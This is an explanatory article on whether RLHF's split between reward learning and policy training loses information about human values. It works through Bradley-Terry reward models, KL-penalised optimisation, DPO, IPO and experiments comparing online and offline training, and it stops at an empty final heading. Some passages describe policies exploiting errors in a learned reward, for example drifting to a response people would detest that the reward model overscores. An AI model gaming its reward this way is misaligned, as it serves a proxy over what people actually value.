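# Does RLHF's split between reward learning and policy optimisation lose information about human values?

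## How RLHF separates learning a reward from training a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a two-stage method for training AI systems, today mostly language models, using people's judgements of their outputs. Developers first show people several responses to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. They use these preferences to train a reward model, which gives each pair of prompt and response a single number. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and scoring, to produce responses that get high numbers. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reward model scores the policy's responses in place of people during this second stage.

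Critics argue that RLHF discards or distorts part of what people value because it first reduces their judgements to one number per response and only then works out how the system should act. Defenders reply that the later training needs only that number, or that having it improves the training. Much of the argument depends on two formulas, one linking rewards to choices and one linking rewards to policies.

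### Why the reward is separate

RLHF learns a reward separately because paying people to score every attempt, across the hundreds or thousands of hours of experience that reinforcement learning needs, would cost far too much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without the built-in score that such systems normally receive. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a neural network learned a reward from their choices and scored everything else. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a new behaviour such as a simulated backflip.

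In that early version, reward learning and policy training ran at the same time. As the policy changed, people judged new clips of its behaviour, and the learned reward was repeatedly refitted to their judgements. Christiano and colleagues found that this stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, to produce InstructGPT. Most people now use "RLHF" to mean the procedure in this paper. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. The resulting model then generated most of the responses that people compared. It also served as the reference policy, the model that the policy is kept close to during later training. Labellers preferred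 the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### From comparisons to a reward

Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so their roughly 33,000 prompts gave many more comparisons. Each comparison consists of only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

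Getting from such records to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response has a reward r, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

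Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess ratings, where the gap in Elo points between two players gives the odds that one beats the other.

If three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have rewards 2, 1 and 0, then A beats B 73% of the time because their rewards differ by 1, and B beats C equally often for the same reason. The rewards of A and C differ by 2, so A beats C 88% of the time. In this model, the first two percentages determine the third. Much of the later argument concerns people whose choices do not follow this pattern.

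Training a reward model means running the formula backwards, by maximum likelihood: find the rewards under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. If 73 people out of 100 chose A over B, the best-fitting gap is log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. With real prompts there are far too many responses to give each its own free number, so the reward is a neural network, typically a copy of the language model whose last layer now outputs a single score. Gradient descent adjusts the network to lower the average, over all comparisons, of the logistic loss:

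loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

With the rewards above, a record in which A beats B adds 0.31 to the loss, and a record in which B beats A adds 1.31. Training adjusts the network more in response to an unexpected choice than an expected one.

The predicted percentages depend only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to all three rewards, making them 12, 11 and 10, leaves every percentage unchanged. A reward of 2 therefore has no meaning alone, and nobody can tell from the rewards whether the three answers are all excellent or all terrible. Developers choose a zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero.

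The size of the differences also depends on an assumption about how reliably people choose. A more general version of the formula multiplies the gap by kappa, a measure of how reliably a person's choices follow their utilities. The plain formula sets kappa to 1 for everyone, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes versions in which each labeller has a separate value. A gap of 2 with kappa at 1 and a gap of 1 with kappa at 2 both give an 88% chance of choosing the option with higher utility, so the choices alone cannot distinguish a stronger preference from a more reliable chooser.

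### From a reward to a policy

After training the reward model, developers train the policy against it. The policy responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The traditional algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small. This training is online because the policy generates the responses as it learns; offline training would use a fixed set. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, list four networks in the full procedure: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the remaining reward for a partly written response. They also note that developers fit the reward model to pairs of responses, then use it to score responses one at a time.

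If reward were the only goal, the policy would drift towards whatever scores highest, however strange. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the reference policy. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. It is zero when the two agree. A weight, beta, sets how heavily it counts:

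maximise: average reward − beta × KL(policy, reference policy)

This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt x and response y,

best policy(y given x) = reference policy(y given x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: start from the reference policy, multiply each response's probability by the exponential of its reward over beta, and rescale. The short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) rewrites the objective as a constant, beta × log Z, minus beta times the KL divergence between the policy and this solution. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so no other policy can do as well.

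Suppose that beta is 1 in the example of A, B and C, and that the reference policy picks each response equally often. The exponentials of the rewards 2, 1 and 0 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The best policy still gives C, the worst response, 9% of the time because of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Always answering A earns a reward of 2 with a penalty of 1.10, for a net 0.90. Staying with the reference policy earns an average reward of 1 with no penalty. The mixture earns an average of 1.58 with a penalty of 0.27, for a net 1.31. The share of A rises to 87% if beta is halved and falls to 51% if it is doubled.

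*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the formula a second reading, in which the reference policy is a prior belief about what to write, the reward is evidence, and the best policy is the updated belief. On this reading, the goal is not to find the single top response. In the example, the best policy picks A over B at odds of 2.72 to 1, the same odds at which people prefer A to B, so it reproduces the raters' disagreement. This match depends on beta being 1 and the reference policy giving A and B equal probability.

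Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy here either. Raising all three rewards by 10 multiplies all three exponentials by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. Comparisons therefore don't determine the reward's zero point, but the zero point doesn't affect the best policy under this objective. The same paper rearranges the closed form to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, a method called DPO.

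Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Reinforcement learning only approximates the solution, and the formula does not determine how close the approximation is in practice.

### How developers use the method in 2026

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents imitation, reward modelling and policy optimisation as the standard RLHF pipeline, but adds that production systems rarely run it as a single pass. Teams keep updating the comparisons, the reward models and the safety policies.

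The larger change is that developers now use RLHF alongside reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for example by verifying a proof or running tests on code. Developers of the coding model Mellum 2 used only such checks. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt they trained on had an unambiguous test, so they didn't need a reward model, whose noise might overwhelm the training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, says preference training is good at shaping taste but poor at shaping correctness, and reports that teams working on reasoning and agents often skip it.

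Developers who keep RLHF tend to run it last. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes three rounds of reinforcement learning devoted almost entirely to checkable reasoning, followed by a short RLHF phase for chat and style. *Rufus-Air* (2026) also describes a recipe that ends with RLHF, but its developers collected no new human labels for that stage. They took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, left out the human choices that came with them, and used an openly available reward model to score the policy's responses. The split between reward learning and policy training makes this possible, because one team can build a reward model and another can use it. The split also leaves the people who made the original comparisons further removed from the policy.

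Comparisons are still used to train the most capable systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes later training as aiming for the values in a written constitution, and includes "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Neither statement establishes whether the workers' preferences are used to fit a Bradley-Terry reward model that then trains the policy.

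In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Liu and colleagues likewise treat verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, because a program can check only a narrow kind of quality. If the split loses information about human values, it therefore does so in the part of training where no program could detect the loss.

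### What the split can lose

The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, supports the suspicion that the split loses information about human values. Under this theorem, anything derived solely from a set of data cannot carry more information about people's values than the data does. A reward model computed from comparisons therefore cannot hold more information about people than the comparisons do. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) apply the inequality to RLHF in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and add that sampling responses from the policy creates no new information about people either.

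The theorem is sound, but its implications are narrower than they first appear. It can hold without any loss of information. When the Bradley-Terry model is true of the raters, the rewards 2, 1 and 0 reproduce every choice probability among A, B and C. The theorem also applies to any policy trained directly on the comparisons, since that policy is computed from the same data. It covers only what the developers compute from those comparisons, but a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, which has already learned a great deal about people from text. Developers can also add information that the first batch lacked by asking people about new responses.

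Information loss also need not cause value loss. Information loss here means anything in the comparisons that the reward model cannot reproduce, and value loss means a worse final policy. Suppose raters choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time, as before, but A over C 95% of the time. No set of three rewards can reproduce all three percentages. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, maximum likelihood gives rewards that predict 77%, 77% and 91%. These rewards still rank A first and C last, so a developer who wants the policy to favour the best answer loses little. Swamy and colleagues report that two-stage training often gives better policies than direct training on the same data, even though the extra step can lose information.

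Loss can enter at three steps: from values to comparisons, from comparisons to reward, and from reward to policy.

In RLHF, human values are expressed through comparisons that particular people make under particular instructions. InstructGPT's labellers had not written most of the prompts they judged, so they had to guess what the users wanted. They prioritised helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but the researchers told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because that was what the researchers really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not any broader notion of human values. A choice between two answers also doesn't record why the labeller made it or whether either answer was good.

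Reward learning reduces many people's choices to one number per response. The input to InstructGPT's reward model did not identify the labeller who made each choice, so the model had to treat disagreement between labellers as noise. It predicted the choices of labellers in its training data 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. If they chose independently, that agreement rate implies that even a perfect predictor's accuracy would be somewhere between 73% and 84%. The reward model may therefore have been close to the ceiling or about 11 points below it, and the published averages are not enough to determine which.

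The step from reward to policy carries a different risk, because a reward model can reproduce every recorded comparison and still be wrong about responses that nobody compared. Suppose the policy in the running example can also produce a fourth response, D, which people would detest but which the reward model scores at 5. With beta at 1 and a uniform reference policy, the best policy answers D 93% of the time. Liu and colleagues make the general point that a reward can be accurate on average over the comparisons, while optimisation pushes the policy towards exactly the regions where the reward is too high. *Rufus-Air* reports a milder form of the problem and warns that a higher score does not always correspond to a better response.

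Training directly on comparisons merges the last two steps into one. It leaves the step from values to comparisons as it was.

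## The case for training on preferences directly

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to human comparisons, then use it to train a policy. Critics argue that the intermediate step can only do harm, because the reward model cannot add information about people beyond what the comparisons contain, and the policy is trained towards any mistakes the reward model makes, as happened with response D. Developers could avoid this step by fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, an approach known as direct alignment.

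*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces the harm to two approximations. RLHF first replaces preferences between pairs of responses with a score for each response. It then uses a reward model trained on one set of responses to score the different responses the policy produces later. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known direct method, removes the second approximation but keeps the first.

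The separate step also takes more computing power and makes training less stable. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that RLHF requires developers to hold four networks in memory at once, while DPO requires only two. Rafailov and colleagues add that reinforcement learning updates can be very noisy unless developers estimate the normalising term Z(x), for instance with a value model that is itself hard to train.

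### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

best policy(y given x) = reference policy(y given x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

RLHF goes from a reward to a policy. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead, to find which reward would make a given policy the best one. Divide both sides by the reference policy's probability, take logarithms and multiply by beta:

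r(x, y) = beta × log(best policy(y given x) / reference policy(y given x)) + beta × log Z(x)

The first term is easy to compute, because a language model assigns a probability to any response. The second is not, because nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The same beta × log Z(x) appears in both rewards, so it cancels:

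r(x, A) − r(x, B) = beta × log(policy(A) / reference(A)) − beta × log(policy(B) / reference(B))

The logistic function of this difference is the chance that a person prefers A to B, now written without any reward model.

The policy from the earlier example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, with beta at 1 and a uniform reference policy. Because the reference probabilities are equal, they cancel, and the reward difference between A and B is log(0.665/0.245) = 1. The logistic function of 1 is 73%, the share of people who prefer A to B. For A and C, the difference is log(0.665/0.090) = 2, which gives the 88% who prefer A to C. Someone with only the policy and the reference policy could therefore recover every choice probability.

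The policy's implicit reward for a response is beta × log(policy / reference policy). In the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. Each is lower than the original reward by log Z, which is 1.31, so the gaps between them are still 1.

To train a policy, developers put the implicit reward into the logistic loss that they would otherwise use to fit a reward model:

DPO loss = −log logistic(implicit reward of winner − implicit reward of loser)

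Training usually begins with the policy equal to the reference policy. Every implicit reward is then zero, every predicted preference is 50%, and every comparison adds 0.69 to the loss. Each update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and is weighted by the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the loser is preferred. This weight is 0.12 if the implicit rewards favour the winner by 2, and 0.88 if they favour the loser by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. Training is offline and needs no sampling from the policy, so it resembles ordinary supervised learning.

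The substitution does not restrict which rewards DPO can learn. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, then for any reward there is a policy that encodes it, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and so makes no difference. The same cancellation works for full rankings under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining response.

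Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, the models continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Because that version of PPO had the true reward, its shortfall must have come from the reinforcement learning rather than from information lost in a reward model. In another test, the models summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. These results showed that direct training could compete with RLHF, though Swamy and colleagues find that two-stage training often does better.

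DPO still assumes that a global scoring function, with one score per response, explains people's choices, as *Mind the Gap* (2026), a theoretical analysis of preference learning, makes explicit. A fully flexible policy trained with DPO would therefore make the same errors as a reward model on the raters who preferred A to C 95% of the time. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows that two other direct methods can also favour responses at odds with people's preferences, because both assume that adding a third option never changes the odds between the first two.

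### When a preference is almost certain

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model also causes problems when people agree. Suppose everyone prefers A to B. The model predicts that 99.3% of people will choose A if the reward gap is 5, and 99.995% if it is 10, but no finite gap gives 100%. A larger gap therefore always fits the data better, so maximum likelihood estimation increases the gap without bound.

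Under the closed form, the policy's odds of answering A over B are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(gap / beta). If the reward gap is infinite, the odds are too, so the policy gives B zero probability however large beta is.

A preference can look unanimous in the data even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A to B and three people compare them, all three will choose A 51% of the time. If each pair is judged only once, every preference looks unanimous. A policy that perfectly fits data in which everyone chose A would never answer B, although a fifth of people prefer it.

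This argument applies in principle to RLHF as well as DPO, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues say RLHF is less affected in practice because its reward models underfit. Developers regularise these models, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model and loses this protection, though developers can stop training early to limit the damage. This weakens the claim that the reward model can only do harm, because its imperfect fit to the comparisons helps keep the policy near the reference policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues would rather get that protection from the objective itself.

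They begin with a more general objective, which they call ΨPO:

maximise: average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − beta × KL(policy, reference policy)

The response y comes from the policy, and y′ comes from the distribution of responses that developers gave people to compare. The function Ψ, which can be any non-decreasing function, determines how much value to assign to a given probability that people prefer y to y′.

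RLHF and DPO correspond to setting Ψ to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds of y beating y′ are r(y) − r(y′). The average over y′ is r(y) minus a constant, so maximising it is the same as maximising the reward.

Written this way, the objective rewards increases in the log-odds that a response wins. Raising its chance of winning from 50% to 90% adds 2.20 to its log-odds, raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, and reaching 100% adds an infinite amount. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 99.9% does indicate a much stronger preference than 99%. But developers would need hundreds or thousands of judgements of the same pair to tell those two percentages apart, and they rarely have more than a few.

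### Identity Preference Optimization

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is the version of ΨPO in which Ψ leaves the probability unchanged. The policy maximises its chance of beating a comparison response, minus the KL penalty. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, this reward always lies between 0 and 1, so the method needs no limit on how certain preferences can be. The best policy has the same form as before, with a response's average win rate in place of its Bradley-Terry reward:

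best policy(y) = reference policy(y) × exp(win rate(y) / beta) / Z

If A, B and C are equally common among the comparison responses, and each ties with itself, their average win rates are 70%, 50% and 30%. With beta at 1 and a uniform reference policy, IPO's best policy gives them 40%, 33% and 27% of the probability, while RLHF's gives them 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. A developer who switches from DPO to IPO therefore needs a smaller beta to move the policy equally far from the reference.

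Estimating win rates and then running reinforcement learning would bring back the two stages. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead derive a loss that developers can apply to each recorded comparison. Let h be the policy's log-odds of the winner over the loser, minus the reference policy's:

h = log(policy(winner) / policy(loser)) − log(reference(winner) / reference(loser))

IPO loss = (h − 1 / (2 × beta))²

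The DPO loss, in the same notation, is −log logistic(beta × h). It keeps falling as h grows, while the IPO loss is lowest at a finite target. Take a prompt with only two responses, A and B, a reference policy that gives each half the probability, beta at 1, and raters who always choose A:

| h | Policy's chance of answering A | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 | 0 |
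| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 20.25 |

Training stops at 62% with IPO but continues towards 100% with DPO. Setting beta to 10 moves IPO's answer to 51%, and setting it to 0.1 moves it to 99.3%, so beta controls the result again under IPO. DPO still heads for 100% at both settings.

IPO can still reflect disagreement when a pair has been compared many times. If B wins 27 of 100 comparisons, those 27 pull the policy towards a log-odds gap of −0.5, the other 73 pull it towards +0.5, and the squared loss is minimised at their average, 0.23. But with only one judgement per pair, a strong preference and a weak one have the same target. As a result, according to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), IPO pushes harder on pairs whose true gap is small and less on pairs whose true gap is large. A neural network can partly average over similar prompts, but on any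 single pair IPO is stable because it ignores how strong the preference was.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO only on toy problems. In one, they ranked three responses and recorded one comparison of each pair. DPO ended up always giving the top response, however strong the KL penalty, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

Another test used four responses with partly circular preferences. The fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time. The first beat the second 99% of the time but lost to the other two. At one setting of beta, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO the first. The paper attributes DPO's choice to the 99% result, but that explanation is incomplete. If raters compare every pair equally often, the exact Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, which puts the fourth response first. DPO's choice must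 therefore have depended partly on which comparisons the researchers sampled or on how the training ran. The three-response test is better evidence for IPO, because DPO's failure there follows exactly from the mathematics.

IPO has weaknesses too. A response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with, so IPO's best policy depends on which responses developers choose to compare, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains. In the running example, A's average win rate is 20 points higher than B's when A, B and C are equally common, but only about 15 points higher when nearly every comparison response is C. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, the gap between A's and B's rewards is the same in both cases.

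The loss also controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this criticism of both IPO and DPO. Suppose responses A and B each start with 30% of the probability and fall to 3% and 1.8%. With beta at 1, their ratio is on IPO's target, yet 95% of the probability is now on responses that nobody compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that IPO's solution is unique only if the compared responses cover everything the reference policy can produce.

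Even a policy that fits the data perfectly can assign a higher probability to the losing response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is the reference policy's log-odds plus a fixed margin. If the reference policy makes the loser ten times as likely as the winner and beta is 1, the loser is still six times as likely when the IPO loss reaches zero. This follows from the decision to keep the trained policy near the reference policy, but it means a low loss does not show that the policy has learned what people prefer.

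### Which assumptions each method keeps

DPO drops the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry model. IPO drops both, but it still learns from pairs of responses and gives each response a single number, its average win rate. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that developers could optimise IPO's objective with ordinary RLHF by using that win rate as the reward.

Many later methods change the engineering but keep the same assumption about preferences. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists SimPO as an example, since it removes the reference policy but keeps the Bradley-Terry model. A few methods rely on different assumptions about people.

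*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (SPO; Kallus, 2025) keeps one reward per response but learns the curve linking rewards to choices along with the policy, rather than assuming that the curve is logistic. If a tenth of raters' choices are coin flips, even a terrible response wins 5% of its comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model would rate it too highly as a result. A learned curve can level off at 95% instead. With the curve unknown, the data no longer determine the scale of the rewards, so Kallus fixes how far the policy may move from the reference policy and lets that determine beta. His guarantees assume that the policy class contains the best policy, and his experiments, on synthetic data and a Qwen3 language model, are proofs of concept.

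Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, introduced in *KTO* (2024), uses a different kind of judgement, which Raheja and Pochhi describe as only a "good" or "bad" label for each response. They add that its loss treats the two labels differently to reflect prospect theory, a psychological account in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

| Method | Separate reward model | Link between scores and judgements | One score per response | Judgements needed |
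|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | Yes | Pairs |
| DPO | No | Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | Yes, the implicit reward | Pairs |
| IPO | No | None; uses win rates | Yes, the average win rate | Pairs |
| SPO | No | Any rising curve, learned from data | Yes | Pairs |
| KTO | No | Based on prospect theory | Yes | Single responses |

Two further variants relax assumptions about the judgements. DPO normally requires a winner for every pair, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) removes that requirement. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) adapts IPO for cases where an AI system judges most pairs, and uses human judgements to correct the AI's systematic bias.

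All the methods in the table keep the single score. An online version of IPO comes closer to giving it up, because the policy's responses are compared with others that change as it learns. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), another survey, describes this version as equivalent to Nash-MD, which uses a pairwise preference model to look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

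## The case that a separate reward model loses nothing needed

If a separate reward model can only lose information, direct methods such as DPO should do at least as well as RLHF. In practice they usually do worse. Swamy and colleagues cite comparisons by academics, companies and open-source developers in which two-stage online training beat purely offline methods. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also describes DPO as trailing online methods such as PPO, and reports that DPO does much better when developers repeatedly collect new pairs from the updated policy.

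Swamy and colleagues accept that training a separate reward model can only discard information, and try to explain why it still leads to a better policy. Pretraining can't explain the improvement when the reward model and the policy start from the same pretrained model, because DPO then benefits from the same pretraining.

Two traditional arguments for reinforcement learning are weaker for language models. The first is that a learner that acts can observe its own mistakes and learn to recover from them. A language model normally can't delete a token (a word or part of a word) it has written, so it has little chance to recover. The second is that a reward is simpler than a policy, so a small model can learn it from little data. But developers usually make the reward model at least as large as the policy.

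### When both methods give the same policy

Every policy can also serve as a reward model, because the log probabilities it gives to a response's tokens add up to the log probability of the whole response, which can be used as a score. DPO fits this score, measured relative to the reference policy, with the same loss that RLHF uses to fit the scores of a separate network.

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and direct training have the same set of best policies if training finds the exact optimum and the reward model's scores can express exactly the same functions as the scores derived from a policy's probabilities. The proof is simplest with a uniform reference policy and beta set to 1. Both methods then maximise the same likelihood over the same functions, so they find the same scores. RLHF next finds the best policy for those scores, which is proportional to their exponential. Because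 the scores are already some policy's log probabilities, their exponential is that policy.

In the running example, the policy that gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 assigns them log probabilities of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Used as rewards, these numbers predict the same choices as 2, 1 and 0, because the gaps between them are the same. Their exponentials are the original probabilities, so reinforcement learning would return the original policy.

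A second theorem extends the result to DPO with any reference policy. It also requires the problem to be realisable, which here means that the policy class contains the policies that fit the comparisons best among all possible policies.

Both theorems hold even if the comparisons are few or don't cover every kind of response. They also hold if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, because both methods fit that model regardless. The theorems therefore show that using a separate reward model loses nothing compared with direct training, but not that either method keeps all the information in the comparisons.

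The assumptions hold only roughly for real models. A reward model's score need not be a sum of token log probabilities, so the reward model and the policy may express different functions, even though they are nearly the same size and shape. Realisability is not guaranteed for any finite policy either. Training also stops short of the exact optimum. Swamy and colleagues reply that this happens with both methods, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them, but two runs on different data may fall short by different amounts.

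### A controlled comparison

To find out which assumption matters, Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts using offline DPO and an online method, keeping the two as similar as possible. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and first trained each model to imitate about 117,000 example summaries. For offline DPO, they then trained the policy directly on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online method, they used the same comparisons to train a reward model, starting from the same imitation model with one extra layer.

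The online method then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for training the policy with the DPO loss. This is simpler than standard RLHF because the researchers sampled one batch at the start, rather than continuously, and didn't use PPO. They wanted to keep the loss and training settings the same so that only the training pairs differed.

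GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged the resulting summaries against human-written ones for 600 posts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, twice the epochs | 52.2 | Not reported |
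| Online, starting from the imitation model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The online run from the imitation model took as many training steps as one epoch of offline DPO and beat it by about six points at both model sizes. For the smaller model, the online run from the DPO policy beat two epochs of offline DPO by seven points. With 600 posts, a single win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the difference between the larger model's two online runs could easily be due to chance. The gap between online and offline training is less likely to be, since it appears at both sizes.

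Weak tuning of offline DPO is an unlikely cause. In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues say they spent a long time tuning it and got much higher scores than previous work had. They also checked whether online training had only taught the policy to produce answers GPT-4o favours, by measuring how well each policy fitted the comparisons while staying near the reference policy. A round of online training improved the DPO policy on that measure too.

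One remaining difference is that the run starting from the DPO policy also uses that policy as its reference, so it can move further from the imitation model than offline DPO can. That extra distance can't explain the whole gap, because the run starting from the imitation model doesn't have it and still outperforms offline DPO.

A larger problem is that the experiment changes two things at once. Offline DPO uses neither a separate reward model nor responses sampled from the policy, while the online method uses both. The result is good evidence that two-stage training can produce better policies from the same human data, but weaker evidence that the separate reward model is the reason.

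### Five other explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations before settling on their own. They tested two with new training runs, rebutted two with arguments and earlier results, and did not rule out the fifth.

One explanation is that responses sampled from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reply that the labels on these responses come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, not from people. In principle, someone with that reward model could calculate the best policy without sampling. This argument concerns only information, so it leaves open whether sampled responses help an imperfect learner use the information it has.

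Another explanation for the gap is that offline methods fail to keep the policy near the reference policy. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, so offline training can't control it for responses the data don't cover. Swamy and colleagues call this "certainly a contributing factor", but point out that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap, and that SimPO performs well without a reference policy. They also note that all their runs used the same form of regularisation. This last objection is weak, because the explanation is that the same regularisation works differently on different data.

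Another possibility is that online training is an easier search. Extra examples can speed up a search even when they add no information, just as filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve even though the original squares already determine the answer. If online training works this way, more sampled responses should help. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training set by adding prompts from the imitation data. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger.

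Reward models might instead make better use of varied data, such as the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many policies. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, in which the imitation model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. With this dataset, offline DPO won 56.8% of the time, online training from the imitation model 58.8%, and online training from the DPO policy 65.2%. They conclude that variety can't explain the gap, since online training from the DPO policy still had a large advantage.

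The other online run supports the opposite conclusion. Its lead over offline DPO fell from 6.4 points to 2.0 once the offline pairs also came from the imitation model. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because this run only relabels the imitation model's summaries with a reward model instead of GPT-4o. But the original online run also relabelled the imitation model's summaries, so their source may explain part of its lead. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the labels also changed and GPT-4o was now both labeller and judge.

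The remaining explanation is that separate reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of scoring responses: a separate reward model, a policy's log probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward, which also involves the reference policy. On held-out human comparisons, the smaller models had likelihoods of 0.593, 0.567 and 0.526 respectively, and the larger models ranked in the same order. They also sampled up to 25 summaries from a policy and used each method to pick the best. With enough samples, the methods that better predicted human preferences also picked better summaries.

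This supports the explanation, and Swamy and colleagues say they did not falsify it. They consider it incomplete because it doesn't explain why two networks with the same starting point and data should differ at all. The experiment helps distinguish the effect of the reward model from the effect of sampling. DPO's implicit reward could improve on the DPO policy's own samples, but the separate reward model ranked those samples considerably better.

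### Why judging might be easier than writing

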